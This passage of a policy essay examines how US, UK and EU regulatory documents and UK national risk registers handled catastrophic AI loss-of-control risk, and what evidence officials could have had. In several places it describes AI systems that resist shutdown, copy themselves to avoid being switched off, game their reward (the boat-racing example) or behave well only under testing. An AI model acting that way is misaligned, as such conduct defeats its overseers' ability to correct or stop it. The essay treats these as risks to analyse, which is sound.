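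Vought had been blunter in an earlier draft, which OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) opened to the public that January. The draft put "strong" or "general" AI "beyond the scope of this Memorandum" and called it "more theoretical". This category covered any AI that might be conscious, that could match or beat people across many fields, or that could improve its own general abilities to human level and beyond. Apart from consciousness, these criteria fairly describe the systems that most warnings about loss of control concern. The word "theoretical" suggests that Vought left general AI out partly for lack of evidence, but this was a scope exclusion, since no agency finding could have brought general AI back in.

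Vought removed that sentence from the final version without explaining why. The final memo still focuses on narrow AI but does not exclude general AI. Its definition of AI, taken from a 2018 defence law, is broad enough to cover a general system because it includes systems "designed to think or act like a human". An agency determined to address general AI could have argued that the memo allowed it to do so.

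Between January and November, OMB loosened the limit on scope and tightened the conditions on evidence and instruments. In the final version, which dropped the exclusion, Vought added that "evidence-based" regulations for "specific and identifiable risks" could help American companies compete, and that an agency proposing to regulate AI should state a clear public policy need. In the draft, the right response to a risk depended on the nature of the risk and "the appropriate mitigations". The final version replaced "the appropriate mitigations" with "the tools available".

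The evidence test is less strict than its best-known phrases make it sound. Vought wrote only that rules on identifiable risks could be good for business, and he did not forbid rules on risks that are hard to identify. His firmest instruction was that agencies "must avoid" a precautionary approach that holds AI to "an impossibly high standard" and so denies society its benefits. Requiring developers to prove that no future system could ever escape control would probably have broken this instruction, but requiring them to test for dangerous behaviour before release might not have.

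On 9 January 2020, Feldman (2020), a commissioner at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, repeated the warning against precaution in a letter to the agency's acting chairman. The notice inviting comments on the draft appeared in the Federal Register four days later.

Other passages would have helped an official worried about catastrophe. Vought told agencies to work out which risks carry "the possibility of unacceptable harm", a standard that does not require knowing how often the harm occurs. He wrote that the consequences of an AI tool's failure or success could guide how much effort agencies put into regulating it. Agencies also had to compare the risk from an AI application with the risk people would face without it. This comparison favours most AI products. A driverless car, for example, only needs to crash less often than human drivers do. The comparison would count against a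 system that might escape control, because that danger would not exist if nobody built the system.

In contrast to these passages, Vought advised that agencies need not reduce every foreseeable risk and should avoid "hazard-based" regulation, which restricts a thing because it could do harm, however unlikely the harm is. He also suggested pilot programmes, in which an agency exempts an AI application from some rules and collects data on how it performs. This is a sensible way to obtain missing evidence about a delivery drone, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a powerful system stays under control.

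The passage closest to catastrophic AI risk is in Appendix A, where Vought wrote that when people delegate decisions to AI, its "pursuit of its defined goals may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe start from the same problem. Vought did not ask for evidence that such a divergence had ever happened. But the harms he listed were to privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, confidentiality, security and safety, and he concluded that existing approaches to risk "continue to be relevant".

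His reason was that people already delegate decisions in other ways that carry some of the same risks. A company whose sales staff chase bonuses at customers' expense can audit their work, change the bonus scheme or dismiss them. The comparison holds only where whoever delegates can check the work and stop it, so it fails for a system that can hide what it is doing or prevent anyone from switching it off.

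Vought partly allowed for this, accepting that older forms of delegation share only some of AI's risks. In the final version he added that AI "may present new demands on existing risk frameworks", but didn't say what those demands were. For higher-risk applications, he told agencies to consider precautions that are useful when somebody notices a malfunction: back-up systems, ways of controlling what an AI can do when it fails, and ways for people to detect and repair the failure.

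Agencies had until 17 May 2021 to send OMB plans listing their legal powers over AI, the AI-related information they collected from companies, regulatory barriers to AI, the applications they considered priorities and any rules they were planning. Vought did not ask them to list risks. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) states in one sentence that the department has "no information" to give. The department may have had no rules on AI applications to report, and its reply is not evidence of how other agencies answered. But it shows that an agency could respond to the memo without discussing any danger from AI.

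*New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, criticized the memo but called its scope reasonable.

### The British policy paper

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport did not exclude general AI from its July 2022 paper (CP 728). The paper described AI by two characteristics rather than adopting a fixed definition. AI is adaptive, because it learns from data in ways that can make its reasoning hard to explain, and autonomous, because it can make decisions without "the ongoing control of a human". A system that escaped human control would have both characteristics to an extreme degree.

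The department also discussed large language models, which produce text or images from a short prompt, and gave GPT-3, Chinchilla and LaMDA as examples. It listed their risks as leaks of private training data, harmful output and bias.

The obstacle in the British paper was an explicit evidence test. The department proposed to concentrate on issues with "clear evidence of real risk or missed opportunities" and to ask regulators to focus on high risks "rather than hypothetical or low risks". This wording groups hypothetical risks with low ones. Calling a risk low implies some idea of its size, but officials may have no idea how large a hypothetical risk is, and it could turn out to be very large.

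Later in the paper, the department asked regulators to focus on uses of AI with "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk". Mass death is unacceptable, and anyone who can describe how a system might escape control has arguably identified the risk. The concern therefore fails the test because the risk does not count as "real". The department did not define that word or say whether clear evidence meant recorded injuries, a laboratory demonstration or the agreement of experts. Researchers who wanted to satisfy the test could not know what evidence would be enough, and officials could reject whatever they produced as hypothetical.

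According to the ministerial statement that accompanied the paper, recorded in Hansard's *AI* (2022), the government would take proportionate steps against "existing risks" and be ready to identify and reduce new ones "as they emerge". A regulator who followed this statement could act on a new danger once it began to appear, but had no instruction to act earlier.

The paper also limited scope, less obviously, by proposing to regulate the use of AI and not the technology itself. The department argued that most of the risk depends on where and how people use AI. Each existing regulator would apply a set of common principles within its own field. The department objected to a single fixed list of risks because similar applications can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. On this point it cited Edwards (2022), *Expert opinion*, a critique of the EU's proposal written for the Ada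 Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

The department defended dividing AI regulation by sector by saying that new risks were unlikely to "develop in a consistent way across the entire economy". It cited no evidence for this. If the prediction is right, medical regulators should handle medical AI and financial regulators should handle financial AI. But a general system that escaped control would affect every sector at once, so the approach depended on the assumption that no such system was coming.

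In one of the paper's examples, a start-up builds a customer-service platform on a large language model and wants to offer legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. Under the proposed framework, the regulators for those fields would tell the start-up what they expected of it, but the example assigns no duties to the company that trained the model. The principles could in theory apply to anyone involved in making or using AI, but only if a regulator decided that their activities created a risk worth managing. None of the regulators that the department described was responsible for overseeing the training of powerful general systems.

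The department acknowledged that unforeseen safety problems might arise, but wanted any requirements to match "actual risk". It did not rule out new powers for regulators where they were the only workable answer to a "high-impact risk". It also planned a horizon-scanning function, a team or process that looks for future problems, to cover both immediate and long-term risks. This was in line with the government's promise the year before to monitor the long-term risk of general AI. However, the paper told regulators to focus their effort on things other than hypothetical dangers.

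### The European impact assessment

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) names six problems that the proposed AI Act should address: risks to safety, violations of fundamental rights, authorities without the powers to enforce existing law, legal uncertainty, public mistrust, and national rules that divide the European market. The Commission wrote that it drew these from "the available evidence", which, according to a footnote, included public consultations, meetings with interested groups, a resolution of the European Parliament, conclusions of the member states' governments, the work of international organisations, and published literature.

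This is a much looser idea of evidence than the crash record in the lorry example. As evidence of the safety problem, the Commission reported that 83% of respondents to its consultation considered it important or very important that AI might endanger safety. Its case on fundamental rights was better documented. For example, it cited a Dutch court's ruling against a system for detecting welfare fraud and the British Home Office's decision to stop using an algorithm that sorted visa applicants. Even there, the Commission admitted that it was "difficult to quantify the real magnitude of the risks".

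The Commission cited little evidence for some of its claims. It wrote that companies can design toys and digital assistants to influence people below the level of awareness, and its AI Act proposal banned harmful manipulation of this kind. In a footnote, it supported the claim with two magazine articles, from *Wired* and *The Atlantic*, and the public submissions to the White House's 2016 consultation on AI. It also cited academic research for a related point about children. Officials who accepted magazine articles and public submissions as evidence on manipulation were not requiring proof of past harm.

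The assessment includes loss of control on a small scale. In its list of safety risks, the Commission said an autonomous system can do damage if its designers define its task badly. Its example was an industrial robot built to maximise the work rate in a workshop that injures someone in a situation its designers had not foreseen. The source for the list is a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell is one of the best-known scientists to warn that the same flaw could be catastrophic in a more capable system. The Commission also said AI could "disable human agency, control and intermediation", but described this as something a developer or operator might do on purpose.

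Before the Commission could publish the proposal, the analysis had to go to its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that checks the quality of impact assessments. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the Board's verdicts. The first, from a meeting on 16 December 2020, was negative. The Board wanted a firm justification for the choice of four banned practices and better support for the list of high-risk systems. It asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks when AI is complex, unpredictable and constantly changing. It also asked whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market and whether high-risk applications would move outside Europe.

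The Commission proposed no safeguard against general systems that did not yet exist, and neither opinion mentions general-purpose models or loss of control. If the Commission had proposed one, the Board might well have rejected it for lack of evidence, because the question about identifying high risks would have been very hard to answer for such a system.

The Commission submitted a revised assessment on 23 February 2021, and the Board approved it although the assessment gave no figure for the main benefit to citizens. The Board attached the draft's table of costs and benefits to its opinion. By the Commission's estimates, companies would pay about €6,000 to €7,000 per application to meet the requirements, €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs, and €3,000 to €7,500 to have their compliance checked. The table lists the main benefit to citizens, "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights",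 as "Not quantifiable", which a note explains as "impossible to calculate". The Board's one remaining complaint was that the Commission had not justified its cost figures or given their sources.

The proposal did not cover general-purpose models, which developers train for many tasks at once, even though OpenAI had released GPT-3 in mid-2020. The EU added rules for such models only later. The most likely reason for the omission is that the Commission was extending EU product-safety law, which deals with finished products. The Commission noted that the law's procedures for checking products before sale are based on the assumption that they will stay much the same afterwards. It wanted to adapt this approach to AI by setting requirements for high-risk applications, but a language model has no particular application until somebody builds it into something like a recruitment tool or a medical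 device.

### One concern under each text

Suppose that in late 2022 an official receives a warning that, within ten years, a company may train a general AI that copies itself to other computers and resists attempts to switch it off. The official wants the company to test for this behaviour before it releases anything. The table shows the passage in each text that stops this proposal, and what would happen if strong evidence became available.

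| Text | Where the concern fails | Kind of failure | With strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, January 2020 | General AI is "beyond the scope" | Scope | Still excluded |
| US final memo, November 2020 | The focus on "narrow" AI, then the preference for "specific and identifiable risks" | Weak scope limit, then evidence | An agency could argue for action |
| UK paper, July 2022 | Regulators should set aside "hypothetical" risks | Evidence | Test met, but no regulator is responsible |
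| EU proposal, April 2021 | The concern matches no banned practice or high-risk application | Scope | Outside the law until legislators add it |

Strong evidence might be a laboratory test in which an existing model copies itself to avoid being shut down. With that evidence, an American agency could describe a specific risk and state a public need. It would still have to explain why a memo about narrow AI covered a general-purpose model, and find a tool it had the legal power to use.

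Under the British paper's evidence test, the same result would make it hard to call the risk hypothetical, but the risk could still fall outside regulators' remits. The Information Commissioner could ask whether the model misused personal data, and the medicines regulator could ask about its use in a medical device, but neither had a remit over self-copying. Ministers would have needed to give a regulator that job, and perhaps new powers.

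Under the EU proposal, an alarming test result would matter if a company had built the model into a high-risk application, because the company would have to meet safety requirements for that application. Those requirements would not apply to a model that was only in its developer's laboratory.

All three texts excluded military AI, at least in part. Vought left out the federal government's own use of AI, the Commission left out systems with exclusively military purposes, and the British department let defence keep its own approach. Evidence that a military system was dangerous, however strong, would not have brought it under the American or European text. Each government may have had other rules for such systems.

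The evidence claim could still hold if drafters excluded what they considered unproven, because the scope exclusion would then be an earlier evidence test. This is plausible for the American draft, where Vought called general AI theoretical in the same sentence that excluded it. It is less convincing for the EU, because the Commission was willing to ban subliminal manipulation without a record of injuries, and the Scrutiny Board accepted benefits that nobody could calculate. The European omission is easier to explain by the habits of product-safety law or by the drafters' lack of interest in catastrophic risk.

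## How national risk registers screened out AI catastrophe

A risk register is a government's list of emergencies to plan for, ranked by likelihood and impact. Registers cover events that may never happen, and officials can list a danger without showing that a rule to address it would be worth its cost. A speculative risk should therefore have had a better chance in the registers than in the documents on regulation.

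The British government keeps two risk registers. The National Security Risk Assessment is classified, and its 2019 edition listed about 130 risks. The National Risk Register is the shorter public version, with 38 risks in its December 2020 edition. Much of what the public knows about the method comes from *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords' special committee on risk assessment and planning.

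### How a risk got onto the list

Before 2023 the process ran roughly as follows:

1. A government department looked for risks within its own policy field.
2. For each one it wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, which lies somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Where to place it was a matter of judgement.
3. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office unit that oversaw the assessment, had experts challenge the scenario.
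4. The department scored the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. It also described the uncertainty and the country's capacity to respond.
5. Scientific advisers, security officials and ministers reviewed the results and signed them off.
6. A lead department took charge of planning for the risk.

Each extra point meant a tenfold increase, so a risk that scored 4 for likelihood was about a hundred times as likely as one that scored 2. The likelihood score covered only the next two years, although the 2017 public register had covered five. The impact score was an average across several kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services.

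### An AI catastrophe at each step

In 2021, a scenario in which a general AI escaped human control and killed millions of people could enter the national risk register only if a department proposed it. The obvious candidates were the departments responsible for digital and business policy, but they were also trying to make the AI industry grow and had little reason to announce that it might cause mass death. If no department proposed the scenario, the ideological explanation would account for its absence better than any scoring rule. The public can't tell whether a department ever tried, because the full assessment is secret.

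It was also difficult to write a worst-case scenario for AI. Someone writing one for a flood can start from past floods and assume higher water. For AI, the most likely outcome over two years was no catastrophe and the worst was human extinction, and there were no past cases to help choose a sensible scenario in between.

Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in a century implies a chance of about 0.2% over two years and about 1.6% over fifteen, if the risk is constant. The longer window would add less than one point to the likelihood score. But most people who feared AI thought the risk would stay close to zero until somebody built a much more capable system, and would then rise fast. They would therefore have given 2021 to 2023 the lowest available score, however high they expected the risk to be in the 2030s.

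A high impact score could not make up for this the way an enormous loss can in a break-even calculation, because the register's chart capped impact at 5. The death of everyone in the country would have looked no worse on the chart than any lesser disaster that also scored 5.

If the scenario had passed this screening, a lead department would have had to plan for it. Sir Mark Walport, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that officials used the assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but less consistently to prevent them. Emergency services could have done little once an AI had escaped control, so nearly all the useful work would have been prevention.

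The scoring step considered only the likelihood of a catastrophe within two years. This was a limit on scope rather than a standard of evidence, so better evidence of a more distant danger would not have changed the score. If officials had held proof in 2021 that a catastrophe would arrive in 2031, its likelihood within two years would still have been nil.

### What the committee concluded

The Lords committee heard from 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. It found that the assessment was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks and failed to account for long-term ones.

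Roger Hargreaves, the director of the Secretariat, defended the short window by arguing that uncertainty grows as officials look further ahead. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Hargreaves was right that a score for 2036 would have been largely guesswork, but leaving out distant risks also involves a guess, because planners who see no entry will tend to assume that the danger is small.

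Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, saw a significant blind spot in the failure to track how quickly a risk can go from unlikely to likely, which they called its "velocity". A register that officials revise every two years can miss most of such a change, a problem that applies to technology in particular.

The House of Lords committee also doubted the likelihood scores. For risks without statistics, such as malicious attacks, the likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, at least a whole point on the scale. The committee warned that the chart could give planners false confidence. It recommended a five-year window with yearly updates, and a separate 15-year assessment for unlikely, slow-building and very serious risks. It also wanted a second chart that plotted impact against the country's vulnerability. An AI catastrophe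 could have appeared on that chart without anyone estimating its probability.

Officials already knew of other ways to sort risks. In January 2012 the Government Office for Science had published a review of unlikely, high-impact risks that described a system devised by the German risk scholar Ortwin Renn. He groups risks by what is known about them and how governments should manage them. His "Pandora's box" class covers risks whose likelihood and impact are both uncertain and whose damage would be widespread, persistent and irreversible, which describes an AI catastrophe well. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of his system. The British method was therefore a choice, so it cannot support the appraisal claim as a fixed limit on what officials could assess.

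### What the committee heard about AI

The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) is the transcript of the committee's session on technology on 13 January 2021. Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, said that the assessment covered only two digital dangers, cyberattacks and disinformation. He compared AI to steam power, saying that a committee on the risks of steam engines 200 years ago might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of warfare.

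Cave wanted the government to list a small number of outcomes to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and then ask how AI and other causes might contribute to each. He did not ask for an AI entry because he thought it a mistake to look for separate AI risks to chart beside flooding. His approach would work well where AI makes a familiar disaster more likely, but less well for loss of control to an AI, an unfamiliar outcome that somebody would have had to add to the list.

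Simon Beard, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected more directly to the method. He said it considered only the immediate future, whereas technological risks call for action years before they reach their full extent. He also said it gave a lot of attention to attacks, some to accidents and very little to risks that build up across a whole system. He had seen the same short-term view at the Ministry of Defence, which assessed new technologies before buying them, but only under current conditions, and ignored how they might interact with whatever existed 10 to 30 years later.

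Beard added that secrecy protected the assessment from the peer review his own work would receive. Most of the people who had studied catastrophic AI scenarios worked outside government, so they could not check whether officials had considered those scenarios.

### Covid-19, a risk that was on the list

The government had ranked pandemic influenza among its top-tier security risks since 2010. In the 2017 public register, officials gave both pandemic flu and new infectious diseases 4 out of 5 for likelihood. They expected flu to kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but a new disease such as a coronavirus to kill no more than 100. Lord Arbuthnot, the committee's chair, put the Covid-19 death toll at 211,000 when he opened a House of Lords debate in January 2023. That is more than 2,000 times that limit, a difference of over three points on a five-point scale if deaths alone set the score.

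The mistake was in the worst-case scenario, the step that depends most on judgement. Officials may have reasoned from earlier coronaviruses, which had killed very few people in Britain. If so, those cases made the estimate worse. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, told the committee that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea of a disease killing millions.

The government also failed to act on much of what it did know. In 2016 it ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu pandemic, and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. A participant, Karen Reddin, said that the EU referendum and Brexit left little will to act on the lessons. Another exercise that year simulated a coronavirus outbreak and revealed problems with quarantine and protective equipment. The 2018 Biological Security Strategy devoted one of its 48 pages to implementation, and the government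 had carried out very little of the strategy by the time Covid-19 appeared.

The three procedural claims don't explain this well, because pandemics had a long record, a place near the top of the register and familiar remedies. Enthusiasm for a favoured industry doesn't explain it either. The committee blamed a general disincentive to spend money on disasters that might not happen. Arbuthnot described the problem as asking a chancellor to take money from schools and hospitals for something the world has never seen. Anyone who asked for money to prevent an AI catastrophe would have faced the same reluctance.

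Even so, a place on the register affected what officials did. They put so much effort into flu that Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, described their focus on it as "monomaniacal". An AI entry would probably have led to some meetings, a department assigned to the risk and perhaps an exercise, but officials might still not have acted on the results.

### The government's reply and the AI strategy

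The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (17 March 2022) accepted many of the recommendations, rejected two, and deferred a decision on the most ambitious, an independent office for preparedness under a Government Chief Risk Officer. Ministers had also commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method of the classified assessment.

The UK Government (2023) reported that it had updated the assessment in 2022 using a new method, with a longer timescale, more than one scenario for a risk, and attention to chronic risks, which build up over time. But in the January debate recorded in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe agreed that the main focus was the next five years. Someone who expected dangerous AI in the mid-2030s would have given it almost no chance of arriving within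 those five years.

By then the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 had said that the government took the risk of non-aligned general AI seriously, a statement that required neither a likelihood score nor a worst-case scenario. In July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible for resilience, had also said that the government needed to follow research on humanity's prospects against AI.

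There is little public evidence that the strategy's promises to assess and monitor the risk had much effect before 2023. The government was setting up a unit to study emerging technologies, but the Lords committee noted that there were no plans for the unit's findings to inform the National Security Risk Assessment. The 2022 paper on AI regulation added nothing on long-term risk except its plan for horizon scanning.

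Outside experts still saw gaps. In CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, written in 2022, Ord and two co-authors welcomed the strategy's statement and asked the government to build on it with better foresight, better tracking of AI progress and more technical staff. Nearly two years after the strategy appeared, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) called the UK "inadequately resilient" to the risks of AI. It listed several barriers, including the lack of long-term bodies to anticipate technical progress and its risks. If the government had built a strong monitoring programme by 2022, these writers would probably have known about it, because they worked so closely on the issue. But they were also campaigning for more attention to the subject, and security staff may have done classified work that they could not see.

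### AI in the registers from 2023

AI first appeared as a separate risk in the public register of August 2023. Officials listed it among the chronic risks, which they described but did not plot on the chart of likelihood and impact. Their examples of AI risks were disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. An AI catastrophe therefore still had no published score, worst-case scenario or place in the ranking.

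The January 2025 edition focused on acute risks, meaning sudden emergencies. In July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks, including AI. This format avoids the problem of the short window, but it suits gradual changes better than a sudden loss of control, which would be an acute emergency.

Much of the work of assessing AI had meanwhile moved to the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer of 7 November, the minister Baroness Lloyd was asked whether the government had assessed the national security risk from superintelligent AI. She wrote that the government must take the possibility of such systems seriously and that the institute was building an evidence base on dangers including loss of control, but she did not mention an entry in any risk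 register.

### The American assessment

Congress instead named the dangers in law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could set back civilisation worldwide. It listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies. The agencies could study a danger without first showing that it was likely within two years or had happened before.

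The bill's sponsors introduced it in June 2022, several months before ChatGPT made AI a wide public concern. American legislators were therefore willing to order work on unprecedented technological threats without waiting for new evidence, which counts against a strict version of the evidence claim. But they ordered only an assessment and a plan for protecting the public, which cost AI companies nothing, so it is hard to tell from the Act whether they would have accepted weak evidence for a restriction.

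The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. RAND chose AI as the emerging technology to study. It expected the risk from AI to grow over the following decade, partly because AI could make other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, more likely or more severe. The evidence for AI was much weaker than for asteroids, whose frequency scientists can estimate from craters and sky surveys. The American assessment included this uncertainty in its findings, whereas in a British register it would have made the likelihood score hard to defend.

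## Whether waiting for evidence was reasonable

Some officials set catastrophic AI risk aside because nobody had shown them that the danger was real. Whether that was reasonable depends on what they could have found out at the time, and on how bad it would have been to act needlessly or to ignore a real danger.

### What an official could have found by the end of 2022

By the end of 2022 there were surveys of AI researchers, laboratory examples of systems that pursued the wrong goal, and measurements of how fast models were improving.

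The surveys went back almost a decade. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts gave "high-level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and about a one-in-three chance of turning out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Another team surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the median respondent to that survey gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, and 48% of respondents wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked a similar question in 2019, and the median answer was 2%.

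The most detailed results came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, published in August 2022 by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least some questions. The survey asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was 14%. Almost half the respondents gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero.

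These estimates were uncertain. One group gave a median of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different group gave 10% for the same outcome caused by people's failure to control AI, even though that is only one way it could happen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that one of the extinction questions had only 149 answers. When researchers repeated the survey in 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

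An official could still have learned that concern about catastrophe was common among AI researchers, though many thought the problem could wait. AI Impacts showed survey respondents a short argument by Stuart Russell that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would do serious damage and resist being switched off. About 82% thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But only 27% thought working on it was more valuable at the time than working on other AI problems, and 40% thought it was less valuable.

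The laboratory examples involved the flaw that Russell described. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, the program steered the boat in circles through the same few targets. The boat caught fire and hit other boats, but the program outscored human players without finishing the course. By 2020 researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 such examples. The examples showed that the flaw was real and easy to produce by accident, but not that it would be dangerous at scale, because the people running the experiments could see what had gone wrong and stop the program.

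Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add data, computing power and internal parameters. An official could infer from this that larger models would predict text better, but not which abilities would appear or when any of them would become dangerous.

The most careful forecasts came too late to help governments decide whether to wait. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and competed for prizes. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts' median estimates were 20% for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 6% for human extinction, while the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%. For extinction caused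 by AI, the medians were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups closer to agreement, but it did not, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results from the blog Astral Codex Ten. The gap may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The institute published these results in July 2023, so no official could have read them in 2022, though a government could have paid for a similar exercise years earlier.

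### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of waiting

An official who receives an uncertain warning can make a mistake by acting on a false alarm or by failing to act on a real threat. How much evidence the official should require before acting depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Suppose that a government is considering a safety rule for AI developers that would cost £1 billion a year. It expects conclusive evidence in five years and will repeal the rule if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If the danger is real, there is a 10% chance that it will cause a loss of £1 trillion before the evidence arrives, and the rule would prevent this. (All the figures are invented.) Over five years the rule costs £5 billion. If the danger is real, the rule saves 10% of £1 trillion, or £100 billion, on average. The rule is therefore worth having if

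probability that the danger is real > cost of the rule ÷ expected loss it prevents if the danger is real

which here means a probability above 5%. The other rows in the table change one feature of the case at a time, except the last, which replaces the rule with a duty to report.

| Case | Cost of acting | Expected loss prevented if the danger is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule as described | £5 billion | £100 billion | 5% |
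| The harm can be repaired, so the loss is only £100 billion | £5 billion | £10 billion | 50% |
| The rule drives the industry abroad for good | £50 billion | £100 billion | 50% |
| Evidence arrives in one year, with a 0.5% chance of harm before then | £1 billion | £5 billion | 20% |
| A reporting duty costs £10 million a year and helps officials to prevent a tenth of the loss | £0.05 billion | £10 billion | 0.5% |

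A policy needs less evidence to justify it if the harm is irreversible, and more if the policy itself is. If the danger were the same every year, the length of the wait would not affect this threshold, because a shorter wait would reduce the cost of the rule and the expected loss in the same proportion. Waiting becomes more attractive when the danger is small now and will grow later, provided the evidence comes before the danger grows.

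Most people who feared AI before 2023 thought the danger would grow in this way. An official in 2018 could reasonably have declined to impose an expensive restriction on developers, since the systems of the day could not escape human control and better evidence would probably come as they improved. The calculation also assumes that the rule works, and nobody in 2018 could say with confidence which restriction would. If the rule prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold in the first row would rise from 5% to 50%.

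The argument for waiting has two weak points. Governments need time to act once the evidence has arrived, so the risk continues during that delay. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, allows 24 months for legislation alone. Clear evidence also might not arrive before a disaster, because a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards would give little warning.

Past cases offer some evidence of how often precaution is needless. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a study in which Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged that only four were. One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. In many of the other cases the danger was real, scientists still disagreed about it, or no government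 had restricted anything.

Hansen and Tickner's findings are good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms. The findings do not show what share of all warnings prove false, because Hansen and Tickner started from well-known cases of alleged overreaction, which leave out many forgotten warnings. A count of false alarms also does not measure how much harm they did. One mistaken halt to a technology as useful as AI could do more damage than dozens of mistaken bans on chemicals that have substitutes.

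### The case for a high standard of proof

The formula requires a probability, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone has a usable one. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they call the idea of estimating the probability of such a risk "not meaningful" because there is no past data to check predictions against (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). They argue that governments should not act on such speculative estimates.

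The surveys give a lot of support to those who defend waiting. Small changes in wording shifted researchers' answers, and a larger change shifted the public's far more. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 5% under one format and at about 1 in 15 million under another, a difference of a factor of 750,000. Officials could not base a rule on opinions that depended so heavily on the design of the questionnaire.

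Later results make it harder still to decide whom to believe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers checked the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers were known. Participants whose short-term forecasts had been accurate held no consistent view about the long-term risks. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. Experts gave an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

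That last finding also counts against the officials who waited, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against any policy that depends on a particular estimate of the risk, but a weaker one against a policy that would be worthwhile whether the risk is 5% or 0.5%.

The investor Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues instead that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. This test is sensible for misuse, because a restriction on chatbots achieves little if a terrorist can find the same instructions with a search engine. For loss of control, the whole danger would count as additional, as it would under the similar comparison in the American memo of 2020.

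Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors took a more moderate position in their 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wanted a risk to meet a high standard of evidence before it could justify "highly committal policy". This leaves room for less committal measures on weaker evidence. They also set four goals: classify the risks, research the marginal risk of each, classify the possible policies, and plan which policies to use under which conditions. Casper and colleagues reply that these goals are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. For example, a public database had already classified AI risks before the article came out, so it is unclear what more the first goal requires.

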